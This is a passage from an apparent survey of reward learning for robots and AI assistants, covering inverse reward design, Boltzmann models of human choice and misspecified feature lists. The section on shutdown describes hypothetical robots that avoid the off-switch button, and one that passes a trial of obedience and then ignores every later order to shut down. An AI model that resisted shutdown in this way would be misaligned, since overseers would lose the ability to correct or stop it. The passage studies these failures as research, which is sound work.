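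Robots taught by the instructive teacher had lower regret, which is the reward a robot loses by not knowing the true θ. Their estimates were also closer to the truth on two measures of accuracy, and all the differences were highly significant. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond the location of the maximum, while the instructive teacher visited both areas. The advantage on the two accuracy measures, though not on regret, was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

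A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the teacher to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that have the same best route.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the robot's algorithm, and every true reward was a weighted sum of features on the robot's list. The results therefore show that linearity makes teaching feasible, but provide no evidence about a person who cares about something the list omits.

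### A weighted sum and a complete list

Calling a reward linear usually means assuming both that it is a weighted sum of the listed features and that the list contains everything the person cares about.

Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the state. Someone may enjoy coffee with milk but dislike both black coffee and plain milk. Weights on "coffee" and "milk" alone cannot express this, because both would have to be negative and their sum positive. A third feature for the combination can. Including such combinations makes the list of features longer, since 20 features form 190 pairs.

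In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a robot ignores such combinations. Their simulated designer had a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms. A robot that allowed for these terms learned to act well in new environments, even though it asked the designer only about linear rewards. A robot that assumed the true reward was linear ended up with high regret but little uncertainty, so its uncertainty gave no sign that it had left out the combinations.

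The assumption of completeness is harder to relax. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a finite set of features limits the rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them linearly or with a neural network. If the coffee robot's only inputs are delay and distance from the laptop, no function of them can express the owner's wish to keep the cup away from her lap.

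The safety claims depend on the feature list being complete, but not on the reward being a weighted sum of those features. Dropping the weighted sum means the robot has to average whole reward functions instead of weights, which takes more computation and data. If the list is incomplete, the true reward may not be among the candidates, and the robot is no longer guaranteed to converge on the right goal. The guarantees about deference also fail, because a robot that is wrong about which rewards are possible will also misjudge what it can learn from an order.

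### Lava that the designer never saw

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot treat its hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on training maps made of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about.

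Their model assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training map:

P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ̃)

Here θ̃ is the reward Alice wrote, called the proxy, and θ is the reward she has in mind. The vector φ̃ holds the feature counts of a robot that optimises θ̃ on the training map, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy Alice could have written. The true lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so it drops out of the formula, including the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about the lava weight doesn't change, while it becomes more certain about the weights for dirt and grass.

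The constant takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample proxies or use a shortcut. In the shortcut, the robot works out how it would behave under Alice's proxy on the training map and treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from her.

Even with the right uncertainty, a robot may drive into the lava. Suppose the short route crosses one square of lava, a detour reduces the reward by 2, and the robot assigns equal probability to every lava weight from −10 to 10. The mean is 0, so a robot that plans on the mean takes the short route as if the lava were harmless. If the robot cannot ask Alice for the weight, this route also maximises expected reward. If it can ask her first, its expected reward rises from 0 to 1.6, so it should ask unless asking reduces the reward by more than that. For Russell's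 promise that machines will change only what they are sure people want changed to hold, a machine therefore needs a chance to ask, a pessimistic prior or an aversion to risk, as well as the right uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot risk-averse. It samples several reward vectors from its belief and picks the route whose lowest reward across those samples is highest. In the example, the lowest reward is −10 for the short route and −2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. It would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen gold before, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

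Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant vector to every action's features changes nothing for a robot that plans on the mean, but it can reverse the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case. For example, if the designer's encoding gives one of two actions zeros on every feature, that action is worth 0 under every θ, and the robot will choose it unless the other action is better under every sampled θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average feature counts from training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled θ then did not have to represent the worst case for every terrain at once.

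The experiment had four versions, each measuring how often robots entered lava. The first two gave the robot convenient features. In one, it had a lava indicator that had always read zero in training. In the other, it had two sensors that agreed on every training square, but at test time one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot avoided lava more reliably than the robot that followed the proxy literally, and in the two-sensor version it headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

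The other two versions had no lava feature. Each terrain produced 50 noisy sensor readings, and lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test map, had its own pattern of readings. When the proxy was a linear function of the raw readings, the cautious robot did about as well as it had with convenient features. Some weightings of the 50 readings would penalise lava, and the training data had not ruled them out. When the robot instead passed the readings through a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, every method did much worse. The classifier had to assign each lava square to one of those three categories, and it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

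"No lava feature" thus meant that no designer had labelled lava, although the raw readings could still reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. Targets on their maps are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is red plus green, so a weighted sum of colour values gives a target the reward of lava plus the reward of grass. If Alice dislikes lava and grass, the robot must conclude that she dislikes targets too, even though the colours contain all the information it needs to tell them apart.

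Mindermann and colleagues later made the task easier for designers by having the robot ask them to choose from small sets of reward functions, including some that lead to poor behaviour. In their flight-booking example, Alice's reward has no penalty for overnight flights because the best option in training was a daytime flight. Asking her to compare a \$6 overnight flight with an \$8 daytime one, neither of which is her favourite, reveals the missing penalty. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to better performance in new environments than the original method after as few as five answers.

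In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) present a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then combines the rewards by the same kind of inference. They tested it with real people, on grids and a robot arm. Compared with writing one reward for all environments, the method took 51 per cent less time on average and led to 70 per cent less regret in new environments. It helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, their robot plans using the mean of the inferred rewards, so it would treat lava as the robot in the example did.

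Neither method can learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot ask its questions during deployment. The robot collects a batch of environments it has met, asks about them and updates its belief before moving to the next batch, planning cautiously in the meantime. In gridworld simulations, the robot adapted quickly to new features. It still needs some measurement that changes when something new appears.

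### When the true reward is not a candidate

The robot with the sign error in Carey's paper is a small example of a robot whose candidate values don't include the true one. It considers only two values for the risky action, 2 and 54, but when θ is 1, the true value is −50.

Since hard-coded obedience fails when the robot can avoid the shutdown button, Carey also tries adding a reward for shutting down. If that reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the person gains nothing from it. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise expect to earn once it reaches the button, the robot lets people switch it off when avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button when doing so would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because it can put the button's parts to another use. In that second case, the person can again expect a loss.

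These repairs add obedience to the list of features and give it a weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that, in environments that include a shutdown action and a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward, no agent that maximises a single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. The paper proposes keeping several reward functions and ranking them with safety first, much as Benavoli and colleagues rank compliance above the task.

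Milli and colleagues study the more ordinary mistake of leaving features out. Suppose a robot's reward model has two features, and three possible actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. The third action is best if the two weights θ have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative, so the middle action is never the single best. A person may still have a good reason to order it, such as a third feature missing from the model. The robot follows an order only if some θ would make that action the single best, so it will never follow this one.

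Milli and colleagues simulated a person with noisy judgment giving orders to robots that had too few features, the right ones, or irrelevant extras. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could earn less reward than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra features were more obedient than robots with the right ones, because some θ could explain more of the orders, and they still eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including more features.

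Milli and colleagues also tested a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can explain each one. A trial of ten orders was enough for robots with missing features to earn more reward with the check than without it, and robots with complete feature lists did equally well either way. The check relies on a property of maximum-likelihood estimates, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for a robot that uses the posterior mean.

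Carey describes a case the check cannot catch. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model lacks the feature that separates them, so it treats them as the same action. The robot therefore cannot detect the omission from the person's choices. It predicts every choice perfectly, passes the trial, and from then on always performs the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the trial and then ignore every later order to shut down.

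### Input that no hypothesis explains

A robot can also watch for signs that its whole list of features is wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot infers the rationality parameter β together with θ. If some θ explains what the person did, the robot infers that θ with a high β, meaning that the person appears to be choosing well. If no θ does, the person's choices look almost random under all of them, and the robot's belief concentrates on the lowest values of β. The method keeps the length of θ fixed, because doubling θ and halving β would predict the same choices.

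Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right θ with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features covered, β was low for every θ.

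In a third task, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but they started from a new position, and some of their routes happened to avoid the laptop too. The robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that these people cared about the laptop. When a feature in the robot's model correlates with a missing one, the robot can fail to detect that anything is missing, and only more varied demonstrations will reveal the problem.

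Bobu and colleagues estimate β for physical corrections by comparing the force a person applied with the smallest force that would have changed the listed features in the same way. If someone pushes the arm sideways and the cup happens to sink towards the table, the push looks like an inefficient way to lower the cup, so β is low and the robot hardly updates its weights.

In a second study, another twelve people corrected the arm on four tasks, with and without this estimate. The estimate significantly reduced regret on the two tasks where the list lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference on the other two. Participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, since a robot that disregards a correction avoids learning the wrong lesson but still doesn't learn the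 right one. Disregarding corrections would be dangerous if the person were trying to stop the robot. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative tasks the robot could instead stop and ask for clarification.

A low β can also come from a wrong model of how people choose, and the method cannot tell this apart from a missing feature. For example, the robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole route, so the ideal demonstration dropped the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, so individual demonstrations looked noisy even though the feature was on the list.

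It is also hard to combine with the advice to make feature lists longer. Milli and colleagues favour extra features because these let the robot explain more orders. Bobu and colleagues see that flexibility as the main obstacle to detecting a missing feature, since a rich enough set of rewards will nearly always contain one that fits a single input. A longer list is less likely to omit something important, but if it does, the robot will need more varied evidence to notice.

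### Where new features come from

A neural network can instead learn a reward directly from raw sensor data, without a hand-made list of features. The designer no longer has to guess which features matter, but the network needs large and varied data. Bobu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a single demonstration of a cup moving around a laptop. The person could equally care about the laptop, want the cup upright, or like curved paths, and a flexible network can fit all three explanations.

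They therefore have people teach each feature separately, using "feature traces". To teach "close to the laptop", a person holds the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature's value keeps falling along the way, so a trace of 50 positions yields 1,225 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns to reproduce these orderings and to give all traces similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot then adds the new feature to its weighted sum.

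The low-β signal can trigger this process. When the current features can't explain a correction, the robot asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original correction to update the weight. In tests with a robot arm that lacked one feature, the resulting rewards generalised better than those of a network trained on raw data. When people had to teach every feature from scratch, the method still did better in most cases, but its advantage was less clear with features taught by novices in a simulator. The method also requires that the person can demonstrate the feature, which is easier for distance from a laptop than for slowing down near fragile objects.

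Designers can also ask a language model to suggest features, which might catch omissions such as lava or overnight flights. The robot would still need a way to measure each suggested feature, and a long list of plausible ones brings back the problem of explaining too much.

Other researchers keep the weighted sum for its speed but combine it with a large network. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, train a transformer on simulated people with many different preferences for arranging household objects. The transformer supplies the starting weights for a small linear model, which then adjusts them after each correction from the user. In simulation, the combination made better first guesses than a small model alone and performed about as well as a transformer that kept retraining during the task, with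 far less computation. That speed matters when a person is waiting for the robot. However, because the small model adjusts only its weights, it cannot learn a preference that depends on something missing from its inputs.

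## Boltzmann-rational humans

A list of features determines which rewards a robot can consider. To choose among them, the robot also needs a model of how someone with a given reward would act. Most systems use the Boltzmann rule, which in full is:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), with the sum running over every available action a′.

Here β again measures how reliably the person chooses well, and Q(s, a; θ) is the action value, the expected total discounted reward if the person takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Some systems apply the rule once to a whole trajectory, using the trajectory's total reward in place of Q.

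The rule has roots in both psychology and statistics. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that people choose each option o with probability v(o) ÷ Σ v(o′), where v(o) is a positive number measuring the option's desirability. Setting v to exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann rule. The statistical derivation supposes that an observer knows only a person's average reward. Of all the distributions over behaviour that match this average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) starts from this maximum-entropy problem. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) notes that the rule also describes people who trade reward against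 the effort of processing information.

### What the rule makes easy

If a robot assumes that people never err, a single mistake gives the true θ a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence can raise its posterior probability above zero. Under the Boltzmann rule, every action has some probability under every θ, so the robot can update on anything a person does without ruling out any value of θ.

The rule is also easy to apply because it needs only the action values, which a planner can compute from a model of the environment. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, contrast this with imitation learning, which predicts people's behavior by training on recordings of it. Imitation learning needs a lot of data from the environment where it will be used, and the trained model may not work in another.

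Noise can make behaviour more informative. A perfectly rational cook picks risotto over soup every time, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. A Boltzmann cook with β = 1 picks risotto 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one unit and 88 per cent if it is better by two, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out the size of the gap. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some one-step problems with two actions, a Boltzmann chooser's policy reveals θ completely while a rational chooser's reveals nothing about it.

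Under the Boltzmann model, the robot infers how strong a person's preference is from how often they make mistakes. This works only if people make mistakes because the options are close in value, as the model assumes.

### How β becomes confidence

Suppose a person has one of two goals, and each goal makes a different action better by one unit. The robot initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5 and sees one action. It then gives the goal that favours this action a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β)), which is 0.73 if the robot assumes β = 1 and 0.99 if it assumes β = 5.

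If the person's true β is 1, they take the wrong action 27 per cent of the time. After seeing one wrong action, a robot that assumes β = 5 will be 99 per cent sure of the wrong goal. A few more observations don't solve the problem, because the log-odds between the goals equal β times the lead that one action has over the other. After three observations one action must be ahead, so this robot is at least 99 per cent sure of one goal, and 18 per cent of the time that goal is wrong. A robot that assumes the correct β would be 73 per cent sure with a lead of one and 95 per cent sure with a lead of three.

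With an even prior, β only scales the evidence, so both robots favor the same goal. If pursuing the wrong goal loses one unit, then after one observation a reliable answer from the person is worth 0.27 units to the robot that assumes β = 1 and 0.007 units to the robot that assumes β = 5. If asking loses 0.05 units, only the first robot asks. Setting β too high can therefore remove the robot's reason to defer without changing its best guess.

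Designers often set β by hand. The robot-arm study that inferred β along with θ had to fix the length of θ, because otherwise a careful person with mild preferences would look the same as a careless person with strong ones. Fixing the length amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers a person's biases during the task. It only gives advice, and it models the person's response in two steps. The person first picks the best action they can think of, then compares it with the suggested action. Each step has its own β, because choosing between two options is easier. The assistant maintains a belief over the person's reward and biases, and searches ahead for advice that is useful and also reveals more about them. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, an assistant that inferred biases did better than one that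 ignored them. The simulated people followed the same kind of model that the assistant assumed, so the result does not cover people whose biases fall outside that model.

A single β also treats every decision as equally hard. Lerner replaces it with a function β(s), so that a driver can be reliable on open road and erratic at roundabouts. Data from one person can't identify this function, because halving β in a state and doubling the reward there gives the same predictions. Lerner therefore assumes several people who share a goal but differ in skill. So far the method has recovered known parameters from simulated behaviour in a small gridworld, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments on human data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's comparisons of chatbot answers, varying β so that comparisons distorted by a bias count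 for less in fitting the reward model.

### Duplicate options

Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options gives awkward results when some options are nearly the same. Suppose a person walking round an obstacle has one of two goals. Going left is worth one unit more than going right under the first goal, and one unit less under the second. With β = 1 and one route on each side, seeing the person choose a side raises the probability of the matching goal from 0.5 to 0.73.

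If the map has two more routes on the right, almost identical to the first, the Boltzmann rule counts four options. The likelihood of the person going left is then e ÷ (e + 3), or 0.48, under the left goal and 1 ÷ (1 + 3e), or 0.11, under the right goal, so going left raises the belief in the left goal to 0.81. Going right raises the belief in the right goal only to 0.63. With a very large number of routes on the right, going left would move the belief to 0.88 and going right would barely move it. The inference changes with the number of routes drawn on the map, even though the person's wishes and choices stay the same.

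This matters for robots because physical movements form a continuum, in which some trajectories have many close neighbours and others have few. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for it by dividing each trajectory's weight by the density of similar trajectories:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) ÷ ∫ s(ξ, ξ̄) dξ̄

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its reward, and s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. In the example, each route on the right has a density of 3 and the route on the left has a density of 1. The three right-hand routes together then count as one option, and the belief returns to 0.73 whichever way the person goes.

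Bobu and colleagues tested the idea online with 77 people. When the map had one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw one route on the left and three on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. For this second map, the Boltzmann rule predicted 23 per cent and the corrected rule 47.5 per cent. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. But only 37 people saw the second map, so the duplicate routes may still have had a modest effect.

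The evidence from a real robot arm is more mixed. A robot cannot list every possible trajectory, so it compares a demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and its conclusion may depend on the sample. When the robot learned from one demonstration of carrying a mug past a laptop, the corrected rule gave more consistent results with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but made no difference with 300 or more. When it learned from twelve people's demonstrations at once, the ordinary rule gave more consistent results. Bobu and colleagues think this is because demonstrations in sparsely populated regions dominate ordinary Boltzmann inference, which makes its answer stable but not necessarily correct. The correction also depends on the robot's list of features, since a robot that lacks a feature may treat two very different routes as duplicates.

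### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats each mistake as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. If the robot knows the reward, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first.

If the robot doesn't know the reward, the human's habit misleads it. Suppose the robot assumes β = 1 and knows that one route is better by one unit of reward, but not whether it is A or B. After the human takes A four times, the robot's probability that A is better rises from 50 to 98 per cent. Random errors would average out over many trips, but a systematic error like this habit shifts the robot's belief in the same direction each time, so more data make it more confident in the wrong answer.

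Human biases are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People regularly underestimate how long tasks take, but a robot that assumes human errors are only random can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. A robot that assumes the wrong bias does no better. If it attributes the student's behaviour to impatience, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

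Chan and colleagues measured the damage in simulation. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a rational planner:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Softening the maximum gives Boltzmann noise, distorting the probabilities P gives optimism or an illusion of control, distorting the reward r gives loss aversion, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness. When people had one of the other biases but the robot assumed Boltzmann noise, its belief after watching them could end up further from the truth than its prior.

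Knowing the right type of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough for the robot to do better than with the Boltzmann rule. A robot that knew the bias exactly could learn more from biased people than from rational ones. In one driving task, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way however much they valued speed, while one who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. With four candidate rewards, the seven-step driver's behaviour supplied 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39, and the three-step driver's supplied 0.70. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true reward, so it remains unclear how often a designer could know a real person's bias this well.

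Laidlaw and Dragan's own remedy keeps the exponential but applies it to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. In this "Boltzmann policy distribution", a person keeps to one way of behaving, so seeing the commuter take route A today makes route A more likely tomorrow. Because there are too many policies to enumerate, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn each random vector into a different policy, rewarding it for policies that are both good and varied. The robot then infers which vectors fit the person it is watching.

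Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted real players far more accurately than the Boltzmann rule, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more data from the same kitchen. It adapted to a player within an episode of less than three minutes. But the reward in Overcooked was known in advance, unlike in an assistance game. They hope that better predictions will lead to better reward inference, but four trips along route A are equally good evidence of a habit and of a preference for route A.

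Some systematic errors shrink as a person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone new to a cuisine. At step t, the person follows the Boltzmann rule using their current estimate of the reward, R̂ₜ, instead of the true reward. The paper assumes that the total estimation error up to step T grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The person's choices are therefore weak evidence of the true reward at first and become stronger evidence over time.

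### Wants and mistakes from the same data

A robot might try to learn people's biases along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They call the process that turns a reward R into a policy π a planner, p, so that π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. A cook who reaches for the rice may want risotto, or may want soup and reliably reach for the wrong jar. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows the policy perfectly.

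Scientists usually handle this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest are useless. One pairs a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. An accurate account of someone's biases would almost certainly be longer than either.

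Worse, any sensible pair of planner and reward (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R) that predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple. In the counterpart, the person has the opposite preferences and systematically acts against them. In the Boltzmann rule, the counterpart reverses the signs of both β and the reward, which leaves their product unchanged. Designers who require β to be positive exclude the counterpart by assumption.

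The argument about simplicity is partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are complex. Whether or not this argument holds, every method of reward inference needs an assumption, not itself learned from behaviour, about how behaviour relates to what people want. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption.

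Shah and colleagues tried weaker assumptions than Boltzmann rationality. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce the person's behaviour. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards. In the other, they had no known rewards but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the premise that people are close to optimal. They tested both versions in 14 × 14 gridworlds on twelve kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and impatient ones, with and without Boltzmann noise.

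On average, the two versions earned about 90 and 86 per cent of the maximum reward. The same kind of network earned 80 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann behaviour and 67 per cent when it assumed optimal behaviour. But when the person was optimal, inferring rewards with an exact planner earned 98 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network as a planner loses more than learning the bias gains. Their full results support this only for people without noise. With an otherwise optimal person who had Boltzmann noise, the exact planner earned 9 per cent, and its average over all twelve kinds of people was 72 per cent.

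The experiment also demonstrates the impossibility result. Without the optimal starting point, the network's accuracy in predicting an optimal person's actions in new mazes rose from 64 to 72 per cent, but the rewards it inferred earned less than 3 per cent of the maximum. Shah and colleagues had removed the only assumption that distinguished what a person wants from the mistakes they make, and the network's predictive accuracy did not reveal the problem.

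### What a wrong model can still recover

No model of people will be exactly right, so reward inference has to tolerate some error in the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how much error it can tolerate when the robot has unlimited data and has learned the person's policy exactly.

Their first result is that a robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The exact probabilities don't otherwise matter. This guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that assumes perfect rationality.

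The second result is much stricter. For the robot to rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best ones, the person must follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, though the robot can be wrong about the value of β.

The difference matters when the best option isn't reliably available. Suppose a cook makes risotto on 60 per cent of evenings, soup on 30 per cent and toast on 10 per cent. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule implies that risotto is worth 1.79 more than toast, and soup 1.10 more. The helper can make soup reliably, but half its attempts at risotto end in toast. It therefore estimates that attempting risotto is worth only 0.90 more than toast, and makes soup. Suppose the cook actually values risotto at 10, soup at 1 and toast at 0, and often makes soup or toast out of tiredness. Attempting risotto is then worth 5, so the helper chose wrongly even though it correctly identified the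 favourite dish. Assuming a different positive β wouldn't change its choice, because that would rescale all the estimates by the same factor.

The robot must also know how the person discounts the future and how they think the world works. Suppose entering a room gives a reward of 90 and leaving it at the next step gives a reward of −100. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the person is indifferent to the room. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 might explain this indifference with rewards of 91 and −100. As long as the robot stays in the same environment and plans with the same wrong discount factor, the errors cancel. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.9, a visit will appear to be worth 1, or 100 if all the rewards are 100 times larger.

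Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a small modelling mistake can still cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. If the discount or the model of the environment is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward, and rewards that far apart have little in common. They also find that very different rewards can lead to almost identical Boltzmann policies.

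These are worst cases, and some are less serious than they sound. Someone who barely prefers one of two options behaves almost the same whichever one it is. Inferring the wrong preference counts as a maximal error on this scale, which ignores how strongly people care, but it would do them very little harm. Skalse and Abate also note that limiting the candidate rewards could rule out the problematic pairs, as long as the true reward remains a candidate. Their finding about environments is harder to dismiss. Even with a perfect model of the person, a reward learned in one environment isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in another where actions have different effects, and a helpful robot often changes the effects of a person's actions.

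The Boltzmann rule can also reverse a preference when people's choices don't fit any reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four chatbot answers, a, b, c and d, and the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for pairs. People prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent, so their preferences form a cycle. In comparisons of a or b with c or d, the average log-odds favour a and b, but the best-fitting rewards are lower on average for a and b than for c and d.

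### Which claims need the exact rule

Deference depends least on the Boltzmann assumption. In the off-switch game, waiting for the person is worthwhile if the harm they prevent outweighs the good they block by mistake, whether or not their errors follow an exponential curve. Finding out what a person would most like also depends little on the assumption, at least in a fixed environment with plenty of data, because the person only has to choose the best action more often than any other.

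Converging on the right goal is more demanding. To choose between a small chance of a wonderful outcome and a safe alternative, a robot needs to know how much better the wonderful outcome is. Under the Boltzmann rule, it infers this from the person's error rates. In the same way, it infers how much of one good the person would give up for another. People who are deliberately teaching the robot also break the rule, because they choose some actions for what the robot will learn from them.

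The claim that machines will ask before acting rests partly on the Boltzmann model. Asking is worthwhile whenever the answer depends on θ, but the robot will ask only if it is unsure enough, and its confidence depends on β and on errors being independent. Designers who are unsure of β should probably set it too low, because an underconfident robot wastes time on questions while an overconfident one stops asking them. But when errors repeat, as the commuter's do, a low β only delays overconfidence.

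## Short horizons and one-step inference

How much a machine gains by asking also depends on how far ahead it plans. An exact planner has to consider every action it could take, every response the person could give, and the belief it would hold after each response. If the machine and the person each have five actions, one step has 25 possible outcomes and ten steps have about 95 trillion possible sequences. Designers therefore shorten the problem, usually in one of three ways.

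Some assistance games model a single decision. The off-switch game, for example, ends after one choice by the robot and at most one by the person. Much language model training also treats each reply as one decision.

Others split the interaction into a learning phase and an acting phase, in which the machine learns nothing more.

The shortcut that roboticists call QMDP, or hindsight optimisation, keeps the long task but assumes that all doubt about θ will vanish after the next step. The machine still updates its belief whenever the person acts, but it makes the same assumption again each time it plans.

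### Learning first and acting afterwards

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares machines that learn and act in separate phases with machines that do both at once. Its first author, Rohin Shah, said on TalkRL that separating the phases rules out three things, including planning around an answer that will come later, as with Alice's pie, and skipping questions that will never matter, as with the Martians.

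The third is helping with a task while still learning what it is. Shah describes a robot that begins by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever the person is planning. When the person starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A robot with a separate learning phase would have to watch someone bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

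The loss from separating learning and acting depends on when the person can be reached. Suppose the right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the learning phase ends while she is still at the office, the robot must guess among three fillings and earns 3.3 on average. If she left a note naming the filling on the counter that morning, there is no loss.

Shah's distinction is about how a system behaves once it is running, not how its designers train it. Human feedback can train either kind, so a system that learned from a fixed set of human judgments could still ask questions and adapt while it works. He also says the paper compares the optimal agents for each model and leaves open how to build them.

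### Planning as if doubt will vanish

QMDP computes the value of each action under each θ, then averages over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ)

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of the machine taking action a now and acting optimally for goal θ from then on. The program solves one ordinary planning problem per goal and doesn't need to search through possible future beliefs.

The price is that information has no value. Compare what an exact planner and QMDP expect from the last decision of a task, made in state s′ with belief b′:

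Exact: maxₐ Σ b′(θ) Q(s′, a; θ)

QMDP: Σ b′(θ) maxₐ Q(s′, a; θ)

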